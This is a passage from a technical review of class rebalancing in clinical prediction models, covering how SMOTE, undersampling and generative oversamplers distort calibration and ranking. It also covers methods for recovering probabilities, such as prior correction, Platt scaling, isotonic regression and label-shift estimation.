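Interpolation makes no sense for categorical features such as blood group. SMOTE-NC, the original paper's extension for mixed data, interpolates the numerical features and gives each categorical feature the most common value among the neighbours, which makes rare values rarer. Suppose 20% of sick patients smoke and the five neighbours are like random draws from the sick patients. The chance that at least three of them smoke is about 6%, so about 6% of the synthetic patients will be smokers. By the formula above, balancing the clinic then multiplies the odds by about 29 for smokers and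 116 for non-smokers, instead of 99 for both.

Voting on each feature separately can also produce combinations that no real patient has. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, voting on the features of ABCDE, AFCGN and HBCDN produces ABCDN, which matches none of the three. If no sick patient could have a certain combination, the true odds of sickness for that combination are zero, and multiplying zero by any number cannot give the positive odds that the model learns.

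Sakho, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Mixed Features for Imbalance Data Oversampling*, simulated data in which only a few combinations of categorical values occurred in the minority class. About 10% of the examples SMOTE-NC generated had a combination that never occurred in that class. The researchers measured each model's PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) against sensitivity. PR-AUC fell from 0.903 without rebalancing to 0.860 with SMOTE-NC. Their own method, which copies whole combinations from real minority examples with similar numerical features, reached 0.954. On a large bank's customer data, SMOTE-NC lowered PR-AUC by 28%. PR-AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so these losses are in addition to any error in the base rate.

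### Records from generative models

A newer approach is to train a model on the minority examples and sample from it. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones, while a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into records step by step. A language model can write each record as text. The formula for the odds applies to all three, with g as the density of the generator's output. If the generator were perfect, g would equal f, and the target probabilities would change only by the constant shift that a class weight produces.

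A good generator may still help. With 25 sick patients, a smooth estimate of the distribution may be closer to the truth than many copies of the same 25 points, and a flexible model could benefit. The evidence for this benefit is modest. In the 2024 paper, Sakho and colleagues compared random forests on six very imbalanced datasets, chosen because at least one rebalancing method had helped. Average PR-AUC was 0.388 without rebalancing, 0.391 with SMOTE, 0.344 with an adversarial network called CTGAN and 0.402 with a diffusion method. The best average, 0.409, came from a simple variant of SMOTE that samples from a normal distribution fitted to each patient's neighbours. On one dataset, this variant took about 7 seconds, compared with 306 for the diffusion method.

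Language models have a problem similar to SMOTE's lost variance. According to *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025), they often generate minority records that are too alike, partly because they favour the most probable next token. Many methods then use a classifier to check that each record looks like a minority case. Such a filter would tend to discard plausible records of sick patients who resemble healthy ones, making the synthetic density too low where the classes overlap. The paper's remedy, training the language model on minority records together with interpolated ones, produced more varied records, but interpolation may bring back some of SMOTE's distortions.

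Very little is known about how these generators affect calibration. Intharah and colleagues counted 418 publications since 2023 that propose a generative oversampler, but found no study that compared such generators with both SMOTE and unaltered data across many datasets and also measured calibration. The audit of 91 oversampling methods by Hassanat and colleagues found worse calibration in 77–93% of cases, but it tested deep generators separately. In that separate test, on a dataset with well-separated classes, 10–13% of the examples from one type of generator lay closest to a withheld majority case, compared with 22% of SMOTE's, but the generator still gave no improvement over a class weight.

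*Creation begins with understanding* (2026) is an example of a study whose evaluation can miss the shift in predicted risks. Its researchers had a language model design a method for synthesising patient records, which they used to help predict death within a year. They added 458 synthetic patients to each class. Adding equal numbers still changes the base rate, because it brings the class proportions closer to equal. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The method scored 0.578, where chance would score 0.5. Sakho and colleagues prove that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy on a test set reweighted to make both classes equally common, so it cannot show whether the predicted risks match the real death rate. The researchers also compared the predicted risks of real and synthetic patients, but they estimated those risks with a class-weighted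 logistic regression, and the weighting had already shifted its probabilities.

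## What experiments found about calibration and ranking

The odds formula describes what a model would learn from rebalanced data under ideal conditions. Researchers have trained thousands of models on data from real and simulated patients, with and without rebalancing. Their results show how closely ordinary models follow the formula, and whether rebalancing improves how well they rank patients even though it distorts their probabilities.

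### Ovarian tumours

The case study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour. All had surgery, which showed that 20% of the tumours were malignant. The researchers trained their models on 2,695 of the women, 518 of whom had cancer, and kept the other 674 for testing. They left one version of the training data unaltered and balanced three others by undersampling, duplication and SMOTE respectively. On each version they fitted an ordinary logistic regression and one with a penalty on large feature weights. The features were age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small projections inside it.

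All eight models ranked the women about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.80, but their probabilities were very different. The calibration intercepts were 0.06 and 0.05 for the models trained on the unaltered data, and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those trained on balanced data. The training data contained 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing multiplied the odds of malignancy by 2,177/518, or 4.2. The formula therefore predicts an intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44, which lies within the 95% confidence intervals of both the smallest and the largest shift.

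With a cut-off of 50%, the models trained on unaltered data detected only about 30% of the cancers, at a specificity of 96%. Balancing the data raised this sensitivity to around 70% and lowered the specificity to around 76%. Lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the unaltered training data, had a similar effect without balancing.

The researchers then simulated 24 kinds of dataset by combining two training sizes (2,500 and 5,000 patients), four numbers of features (from 3 to 24) and three base rates. They generated 2,000 datasets of each kind and tested every model on 100,000 further patients. For models trained on unaltered data, the median intercepts stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. For models trained on balanced data, they were −0.7 or lower at a base rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The formula gives −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 for these base rates.

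Balancing never produced a higher median AUROC than the unaltered data. Undersampling often produced a lower one, especially with few sick patients and many features. In the most extreme case, it left about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients to fit 24 feature weights, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge because, with so few patients, the features could perfectly separate the sick from the healthy. Calibration slopes fell below 1 after SMOTE, as expected from the narrower spread of synthetic patients, and to a lesser extent after duplication. The probabilities were therefore too extreme as well as too high.

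### Net benefit

*Net benefit* measures how much these errors matter for decisions. Doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least t accept up to (1−t)/t false alarms for each sick patient found. Each false alarm therefore costs t/(1−t) as much as finding a sick patient gains, and the net benefit is

(TP − FP × t/(1−t)) / N,

where TP is the number of sick patients treated, FP the number of healthy patients treated and N the number of all patients. Treating nobody scores 0. A model is useful at a given threshold only if it scores higher than treating nobody and higher than treating everybody.

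In the ovarian data, the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so doctors would have done better to refer nobody for surgery than to follow them. A rough calculation shows why at a threshold of 50%, where a false alarm counts as much as a cancer found. The test data had 140 malignant and 534 benign tumours. A balanced model with 72% sensitivity and 76% specificity selects about 101 women with cancer and 128 without, for a net benefit of −0.04. The model trained on unaltered data selects about 43 women with cancer and 21 without, for a net benefit of +0.03.

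The balanced model finds more than twice as many cancers, but with more false alarms than a doctor who chose a 50% threshold is willing to accept. A doctor who would accept more false alarms can choose a lower threshold on the unaltered model. The balanced model overstates risk, so a doctor who sets its threshold at 30% refers women whose true risk is as low as 9%, and accepts up to ten false alarms per cancer instead of about two.

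### Other learning algorithms

Logistic regression is a simple model, and the results might not carry over to more flexible ones. To find out, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 kinds of dataset with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. Besides logistic regression and random forests, they tested four algorithms:

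- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes.
- XGBoost adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
- RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble are ensembles with undersampling built in.

Each algorithm was trained on the unaltered data and on data rebalanced in four ways: undersampling, duplication, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a step that removes examples whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

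At a base rate of 20%, the four algorithms without built-in undersampling were well calibrated on unaltered data but overestimated risk after nearly every correction. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which have built-in undersampling, overestimated risk even on unaltered data. Their median intercepts were about −1.3, close to the −ln 4, or −1.39, that the formula gives for balancing these classes. A developer can therefore shift the base rate a model learns by choosing an algorithm that undersamples, even if the data is left unaltered.

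Random forests trained on duplicated records were the exception, and often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. This fits the earlier argument that duplication has little effect on such trees. But the exception did not hold in the researchers' case study, which used the records of 34,098 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict death within 90 days. They trained on 976 patients, 166 of whom died, and tested on the rest. Every correction, including duplication with a random forest, led to overestimated risks. A random forest trained on unaltered data had the best AUROC.

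Rebalancing sometimes made Brier scores much worse. At a base rate of 2%, assigning everyone a risk of zero gives a score of 0.02. Logistic regression trained on unaltered data also scored 0.02, but it scored 0.19 after undersampling, 0.16 after duplication and 0.15 after SMOTE.

Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration often failed to restore the calibration lost through rebalancing. Their method added a constant to each model's log-odds, which corrects the intercept but cannot change the slope. At the 2% base rate, XGBoost's median slope was 0.84 on unaltered data, 0.52 after undersampling, 0.25 after duplication and 0.22 after SMOTE. A method that also adjusts the slope might correct this. In a few scenarios, mostly with undersampling, recalibrated support vector machines and random forests did slightly better with rebalancing than without it.

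### Retraining published clinical models

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on data from real patients, who may be more complex than simulated ones. The researchers assembled ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class proportions, which were made equal by undersampling, duplication or SMOTE. Median Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Median AUROC fell by 0.002 after duplication, 0.01 after SMOTE and 0.004 after undersampling, though the drop after undersampling could be chance.

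The table checks the odds formula on real data by comparing some of the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report with the formula's prediction.

| Outcome and model | Base rate | Formula | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
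| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Logistic regression follows the formula closely after all three methods, and all five models follow it fairly closely after undersampling. The flexible models depart from it after SMOTE, and the boosted trees in the last row also depart from it after duplication. This is likely because boosted trees can learn where the copied or synthetic patients lie and raise the predicted risk mainly there, so a new patient elsewhere gets a smaller increase. These models are still not well calibrated, despite their smaller intercepts. For the boosted trees in the last row, the slope fell from 0.87 on unaltered data to 0.66 after duplication and 0.71 after SMOTE.

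The sepsis dataset is a useful test because its model predicts survival, the common outcome at 92.6%. Balancing should make the model underestimate the probability of survival, with a calibration intercept of +2.53. The three methods gave intercepts of 2.53, 2.54 and 2.54.

One of the supposedly unaltered models seems to have been balanced already. It predicts cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes, about 3% of whom died. Its intercept was −3.30 and its Brier score was 0.201, whereas predicting zero for everyone would score about 0.03. Class weights in the original code would explain both figures. If so, the comparison understates the effect of rebalancing for that dataset.

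Yang and colleagues' study included the most models. They presented early work in *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling on the performance of prediction models* (Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022). For the full version in 2024, they developed 1,566 models on four health databases and also tested them on databases they had not been trained on, because a benefit of rebalancing might appear only when a model is used on patients from elsewhere. According to Intharah and colleagues, duplication and undersampling generally did not raise AUROC on those databases either, and they led to overestimated risks.

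### When rebalancing improves the ranking

The evidence on ranking is more mixed than the evidence on calibration. In the simulations by Carriero and colleagues with a base rate of 2%, the effect on median AUROC depended on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Unaltered | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
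| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The gain for support vector machines is large, but it only brings them level with logistic regression on unaltered data, so a developer who can choose the algorithm gains nothing. The simulated features followed normal distributions, which suit logistic regression, so the comparison could turn out differently on data with more complicated patterns.

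According to Intharah and colleagues, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) similarly found that balancing methods helped the weaker algorithms that earlier studies had favoured but did not improve the predictions of strong algorithms for tabular data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor also observed that earlier studies had shown the value of balancing by concentrating on the settings where it helps.

A 2019 benchmark by Kovács gives the best independent evidence for oversampling. It tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four algorithms, none of them a strong ensemble. Average AUROC rose from 0.857 without oversampling to 0.900 with SMOTE for a support vector machine, and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree. Moving the threshold could not have produced these gains. Someone who has to use a single tree, perhaps because doctors want to read its rules, has a good reason to try oversampling.

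Among the published clinical models, Andersen and colleagues found one clear improvement, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. The data had 3.7 million measurements and a base rate of 1.85%, and undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. They suggest that undersampling made the common class less dominant and changed how the trees split the data. But PR-AUC, which depends more on the cases at the top of the ranking, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Undersampling seems to have improved the ranking further down but made it worse at the top.

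That difference matters because rebalancing is easiest to justify when a use needs only a ranking or a label. A clinic with ten free appointments a day can give them to the ten patients with the highest scores, whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities. But rebalancing is still worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, and the clinic would care about the top of the list, where undersampling made the blood sugar model worse.

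When the goal is to assign labels, the alternative to rebalancing is to move the threshold. Intharah and colleagues benchmarked six algorithms on 110 datasets. SMOTE beat unaltered data in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity), but in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by PR-AUC. So most of the improvement came from flagging more patients. With random forests and boosted trees, a threshold tuned on unaltered training data gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

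### Who runs the comparison

Papers that propose a new method report much better results. Intharah and colleagues collected 1,511 comparisons between SMOTE and newer methods, mostly SMOTE variants, from the papers that introduced those methods. The new method won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method, the researchers declared it the best overall. The exception was the only study whose researchers had registered their protocol in advance.

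The differences were much smaller in independent tests. In Kovács's benchmark, the best oversampler for each algorithm beat plain SMOTE by 0.003 to 0.009 in average AUROC. In the survey's own benchmark, none of ten alternatives to SMOTE beat it on AUROC or PR-AUC with random forests or boosted trees at fixed settings.

Some of the gap probably comes from how researchers choose settings. In 49% of the survey's 71 empirical studies, researchers chose their method's settings, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data. One team tried 294 configurations of its own method and two of SMOTE. The choice of measures also contributes, since G-mean and sensitivity reward a model for flagging more patients. None of the 71 studies reported calibration, so they could not have detected the main harm.

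### Copies of test patients in the training data

Some studies report far larger gains in AUROC than any of these. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. About 10% did. A random forest's AUROC rose from 0.82 on the original data to 0.93 with SMOTE and 0.96 with ADASYN, a variant that makes more synthetic patients where the classes overlap. Calibration worsened, but they argue such a model can still be useful when staff only need to tell low-risk patients from high-risk ones.

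The argument is sound, but the gains may not be real. Welvaars and colleagues write that they resampled only the training set, but they also say they calculated the scores by cross-validation "per dataset". Cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The "per dataset" wording suggests that they may have tested the models on resampled patients.

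The reported precision, the share of flagged patients who did return, also suggests that the test data were balanced. After undersampling, a decision tree's AUROC was almost unchanged (0.73 and 0.74), while its sensitivity rose from 4% to 66%. A model that flags many more patients without ranking them better should have lower precision, but precision rose from 25% to 68%. Flagging 66% of the patients who return and 31% of the others gives a precision of 68% if the two groups are equally large, but only 19% if a tenth of patients return.

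Testing on oversampled data inflates AUROC more than testing on undersampled data. When a developer oversamples before dividing the data, copies of a test patient, or synthetic patients made from that patient, can end up in the training data. The model's AUROC then rises because it has effectively already seen the test patient. Undersampling makes no copies, and it raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83.

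Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured this effect on 15 datasets of features extracted from medical scans. Oversampling before the split inflated AUROC by up to 0.34, compared with at most about 0.04 for undersampling. In a simulation with random outcomes, where no model could truly do better than chance (0.5), oversampling before the split produced AUROCs of up to 0.90. It also made Brier scores look better by up to 0.18, so it can hide the damage to calibration as well as create a false gain in ranking.

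This mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply existing resampling methods and obtained the full text of 110. In 46 of them, the researchers resampled all the data before splitting it. After adjusting for the growing number of papers over time, they estimate that 37% of applications make this mistake, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. Only two of the 110 papers assessed calibration. Demircioğlu found a lower rate in a small review of research on medical scans, where 5 of 34 papers probably made the mistake. A reader who sees a large gain from oversampling should first check when the researchers split the data.

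### How far the results reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables of patient records, typically with fewer than 50 features. There, overestimation of risk is common but not universal. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling and found 14. Calibration was worse after oversampling in nine, no worse in four and mixed in one.

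The three main comparisons also made the classes equal in size, which is a drastic change when the outcome is rare. Andersen and colleagues note that a milder ratio, such as 1 to 4, might distort the probabilities less. By the odds formula, the improvement would be modest for very rare outcomes. At a base rate of 1%, moving to a ratio of 1 to 4 still multiplies the odds by about 25, so a true risk of 1% would be predicted as 20%.

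Newer models for tables do not seem to need rebalancing either. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. When Intharah and colleagues used SMOTE to balance the data for a recent version, its AUROC fell by a median of 0.017 and its Brier score worsened by 0.012.

There is less evidence of this kind for images and text, and the survey limits its conclusions to tabular data. It cites a 2021 study in which image classifiers trained on data with many rare classes were more overconfident than those trained on equally common classes. Rebalancing in a second stage of training did not remove the difference. A large network can fit its few rare examples almost perfectly, whatever their share of the data, so it may be hard to predict the probabilities it will give to new cases from class counts alone.

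## Correcting probabilities after rebalancing

A developer who has balanced the clinic's records can often recover usable probabilities from the model's predictions without retraining it. If the developer knows the class proportions before and after rebalancing, a formula may be enough. If the formula doesn't correct the predictions well, the developer needs some patients whose outcomes are known. If the model will be used at a clinic where nobody has measured the base rate, the developer has to estimate that rate from the model's predictions.

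### Reversing a known change

Balancing the clinic's classes multiplied the odds of disease by 99, so dividing by 99 undoes it. In general,

corrected odds = predicted odds × (real class odds ÷ training class odds).

This is called *prior correction*. Suppose the balanced model gives a patient a probability of 92%. The odds are 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 0.116, or a probability of about 10%. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 4.6 from every prediction. Neural network researchers call this subtraction logit adjustment.

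Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) wrote the correction for undersampling in terms of β, the share of common-class records that the developer kept. If the undersampled model predicts p_s, the corrected probability is

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1).

In the clinic, β is 100/9,900, or about 0.0101, and the formula again corrects 92% to about 10%. The developer chose β and so does not need to estimate it.

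The same correction works for any number of classes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the general form, which multiplies each class's probability by its real share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model might be trained on equal numbers of healthy people, flu patients and pneumonia patients, then used in a clinic where the shares are 90%, 8% and 2%. If the model gives someone probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the corrected probabilities are 84%, 11% and 5%, which makes pneumonia the least likely diagnosis instead of the most likely.

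Piccininni and colleagues propose a *plug-in estimator* for models trained on artificially balanced data. Such an estimator inserts a model's estimates into a formula that holds for true probabilities. They tested it with logistic regression and tree-based models on simulated data and records from the International Stroke Trial. Without correction, the models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated. The plug-in estimator generally improved calibration and left AUROC unchanged.

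Prior correction gives the wrong probabilities if the developer uses the wrong base rate. A developer who believes that 2% of the clinic's patients are sick, when 1% are, will roughly double every patient's odds and give an 18% risk to patients whose true risk is 10%. Prior correction also assumes that the model accurately learned the proportions in the balanced data. The forest models trained on undersampled wildfire data, described earlier, did not, and the developer could not have detected this from the formula.

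### Matching a known average

Sometimes a developer knows the base rate where the model will run, but not why the model's average prediction differs from it. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of a country that has records of how common each subtype of a disease is but never measured the markers that the model uses. The developer can't retrain the model on these records, but can adjust its predictions until their average matches the known rate.

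Infinitely many adjustments can correct a model's average prediction, and the choice matters. In the clinic, the balanced blood-test model has an average prediction of about 18%, which is 17 percentage points too high. Subtracting 17 points from every prediction would fix the average but give people with a negative test a probability of −7%. Dividing all the odds by 99 also fixes the average, and it gives the correct probabilities of 9.2% and 0.1%. Earlier work proved that subtraction always lowers the Brier score but can raise cross-entropy, while scaling the odds always lowers cross-entropy but can raise the Brier score. For every proper loss, Heiser and colleagues construct an adjustment that is guaranteed to lower that loss and keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. The guarantee requires knowing the exact class proportions, though in their experiments approximate proportions usually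 helped too.

The average loss can fall while some patients' probabilities are still wrong. Choosing a sensible adjustment requires an assumption about how the new cases differ from the old ones. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies this problem with a focus on credit risk, and finds assumptions about the model's AUROC useful for designing the adjustment.

### Recalibration on patients with known outcomes

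*Recalibration* fits a map from the model's scores to probabilities, using patients whose outcomes are known. These patients must not have been used in training, and the sick and healthy must appear in their original proportions. Undersampling leaves thousands of healthy patients available for this, but sick patients are scarce, and each one kept for recalibration is one fewer to train on.

The simplest map adds a constant to every log-odds, which multiplies all the odds by one number. The best constant makes the average prediction equal the observed share of sick patients. Estimating it takes few events (sick patients, in the clinic). When most risks are low, the standard error of the constant is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events the standard error is about 0.2, so the 95% interval covers a factor of about 1.5 in the odds either way, which is small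 compared with the factor of 99 to be removed. But a constant can't correct predictions that are too extreme, which is why it often failed in the experiments by Carriero and colleagues.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression with the model's output as its only feature, so it has a slope as well as a constant. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. Many developers now feed it probabilities instead:

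log-odds of disease = a + b × predicted probability.

In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove that this version cannot correct a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. The true log-odds are the model's log-odds plus a constant, and a linear function of the model's probability cannot reproduce them. In the clinic, patients with predictions of 50% and 90% from the balanced model have true risks of 1% and 8.3%. A line that matches both true risks gives 13% to a patient with a prediction of 99%, whose true risk is 50%, and it can't give any patient more than about 14%.

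The fix is to use the model's log-odds as the feature. A perfect undersampled model then needs a slope of 1 and a constant of ln β, which is the same as prior correction but learned from data. The predicted probability is still the right feature if the model pulls its probabilities towards 50% along an S-shaped curve, as some algorithms do, because the true log-odds are then a linear function of the predicted probability. Phelps and colleagues prove that this remains true after undersampling.

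*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the held-out patients by score and treats each one as a separate group. Whenever a group has a higher share of sick patients than the next group up, the method merges the two. Suppose five patients, from the lowest score to the highest, turn out healthy, healthy, sick, healthy and sick. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so they merge and both get a probability of 50%. The others get 0%, 0% and 100%. With more patients, the steps between probabilities become smaller, but the method can still assign exactly 0% or 100%, and a single wrong prediction of that kind makes cross-entropy infinite.

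None of these maps can restore a ranking that SMOTE has distorted.

### How many events each method needs

Phelps and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew every true probability. They made up the outputs of four models rather than training any: one that had learned the undersampled data perfectly, one that pulled probabilities towards 50%, one that pushed them towards 0 and 1, and one with random errors. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) when the base rate was 2.1% and the calibration data had 100,000 records, including about 2,080 events. The "smooth curve" column is Platt scaling on the log-odds with a flexible curve in place of the straight line.

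| Model trained on undersampled data | Prior correction | Platt on probabilities | Platt on log-odds | Smooth curve on log-odds | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Pulled towards 50% | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Pushed towards 0 and 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Random errors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Prior correction has no error if the model is perfect, but with an overconfident model its typical error is nearly three times the base rate. Isotonic regression has the same error in the first three rows because it uses only the order of the scores, which those distortions don't change. Its error is never very large, though it is never the most accurate method. Platt scaling on the log-odds seems the sensible default, and the smooth curve seems better for overconfident models if there are enough events.

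At a base rate of 0.22%, 100,000 records contain only about 220 events. For the perfect model, Platt scaling on the log-odds still worked well with that few, with a typical error of 0.018 percentage points. The smooth curve had an error of 0.045, no better than ordinary Platt scaling, and isotonic regression had an error of 0.082, more than a third of the base rate. With ten times as many records, or about 2,200 events, the smooth curve's error fell to 0.006 and isotonic regression's to 0.041. For the model with random errors, isotonic regression needed about 20,000 events to beat prior correction. These numbers come from one set of simulations and will vary with the spread of risks, but they suggest that fitting a line is better with a few hundred events and that the more flexible methods need thousands.

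A developer with real data may not notice a bad choice of correction method. At the 0.22% base rate, ordinary Platt scaling severely underestimated the highest risks, even with a million records, but its Brier score of 0.00213 matched that of the exact correction to three significant digits. Phelps and colleagues also warn about choosing among models after recalibration. A developer who applied ordinary Platt scaling to all four models in their study and picked the best result would have chosen the model that pulled probabilities towards 50% over the perfect one.

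### Estimating an unknown base rate

Lipton, Wang and Smola's *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes a hypothetical model trained in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January, before any of the new patients have confirmed diagnoses, the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of them. The disease has clearly become more common, but the model still uses the old base rate and may be missing cases, so the true rate could be higher than 5%.

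The problem is solvable if sick patients look the same in January as in August, and healthy ones do too. This assumption, called *label shift*, is the one behind prior correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) estimate the new base rate with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between correcting the predictions and updating the base rate:

1. Start with a guess for the new base rate, usually the rate in the training data.
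2. Use prior correction to adjust every new patient's probability to the current guess.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities. This average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a developer uses the balanced blood-test model at a second clinic, where nobody knows that 5% of patients are sick. About 13% of patients test positive. The model gives them a 90.9% probability of being sick and gives the rest 9.9%, so its average prediction is 20.5%. The developer takes this average as the first estimate of the clinic's base rate. Correcting the predictions from a base rate of 50% to 20.5% lowers their average to 11.8%, which becomes the next estimate. Further rounds give 8.7% and 7.3%. The estimate is 5.2% after ten rounds and settles at 5%.

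The estimate stops changing when it reaches the base rate that makes the new patients' features most probable. In the second clinic, a base rate of 20.5% would imply far more positive tests than there were. At 5%, the expected share of positive tests matches the observed one, and another round of correction changes nothing.

Lipton and colleagues use the model's error rates instead of its probabilities. The *confusion matrix* records how often the model assigns each label to patients of each true class. With two classes it comes down to the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which under label shift are the same in both clinics. The share of patients whom the model flags must then satisfy

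share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate),

so

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The blood test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%, and 13.05% of patients in the second clinic test positive. These figures give an estimated prevalence of (0.1305 − 0.09)/(0.90 − 0.09), or 5%, in one step. With more than two classes, the calculation requires inverting a matrix instead of dividing. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the matrix is invertible, the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, even if the model's probabilities are biased. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates.

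A weak model still gives a poor estimate from a limited sample, because the calculation magnifies any error in the share flagged by dividing it by the small difference between the model's flag rates for sick and healthy patients. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error for the blood test is about 1.3 percentage points. For a model that flags 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, it is about 13 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

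The estimate can also be negative. In the original clinic, where 1% of patients are sick, fewer than 9% of a random sample of 1,000 patients will test positive nearly one time in five, and the formula then gives a base rate below zero. Sipka and colleagues find that such estimates are common in practice. They consider only possible base rates and choose the ones that make the observed labels most likely. With two classes, this amounts to replacing a negative estimate with zero, but with many classes it changes the other estimates too.

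### Why calibration has to come first

EM assumes that the model's probabilities are correct for the training proportions. According to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), it is maximum likelihood estimation with the model's outputs in place of the true probabilities. Errors in those outputs therefore carry over into the estimated base rate. If the blood-test model's odds were all twice as high as they should be, EM would estimate a base rate of about 12% in the second clinic instead of 5%. The confusion matrix method would still give 5%, as long as the model flagged the same patients.

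Alexandari and colleagues (2020) showed how much calibration matters for neural networks. The usual way to recalibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides all its log-odds by one number. This makes overconfident predictions less extreme, but it cannot remove a consistent bias towards one class. Alexandari and colleagues therefore added a separate constant for each class. With two classes, the result is the same as Platt scaling on the log-odds. According to Sipka and colleagues, EM with this recalibration beat the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues and a later refinement of it. However, Sipka and colleagues' own version of the confusion-matrix method did better still in most of their image experiments, so neither approach is clearly better.

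The developer of a rebalanced model therefore first recalibrates it on held-out patients in the original proportions, then starts EM from the original base rate. Starting from the balanced model's raw output works only if that output is calibrated for the balanced data, as it was in the blood-test example.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) extends the idea to a base rate that keeps changing. The method updates its estimate of the base rate as cases arrive, treating confident predictions as confirmed outcomes. Because the estimate depends on the model it is used to adjust, it converges only under certain conditions.

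Label shift is a strong assumption. Suppose a harmless infection raises the false positive rate of the blood test from 9% to 12% in the original clinic, while the base rate stays at 1%. About 12.8% of patients will test positive, and the confusion-matrix formula will estimate the base rate at 4.7%. Neither method can distinguish this from a real outbreak using the test results alone. Confirming the diagnoses of a few hundred random patients would reveal the difference, and developers should do this when they can.

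### A test on SMOTE models

Liu, whose results for undersampled tree ensembles are discussed earlier, also tested prior correction and recalibration on models trained with SMOTE. The table shows averages over the five datasets, the two kinds of ensemble (random forests and gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost) and ten random seeds.

| Treatment | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
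| None | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

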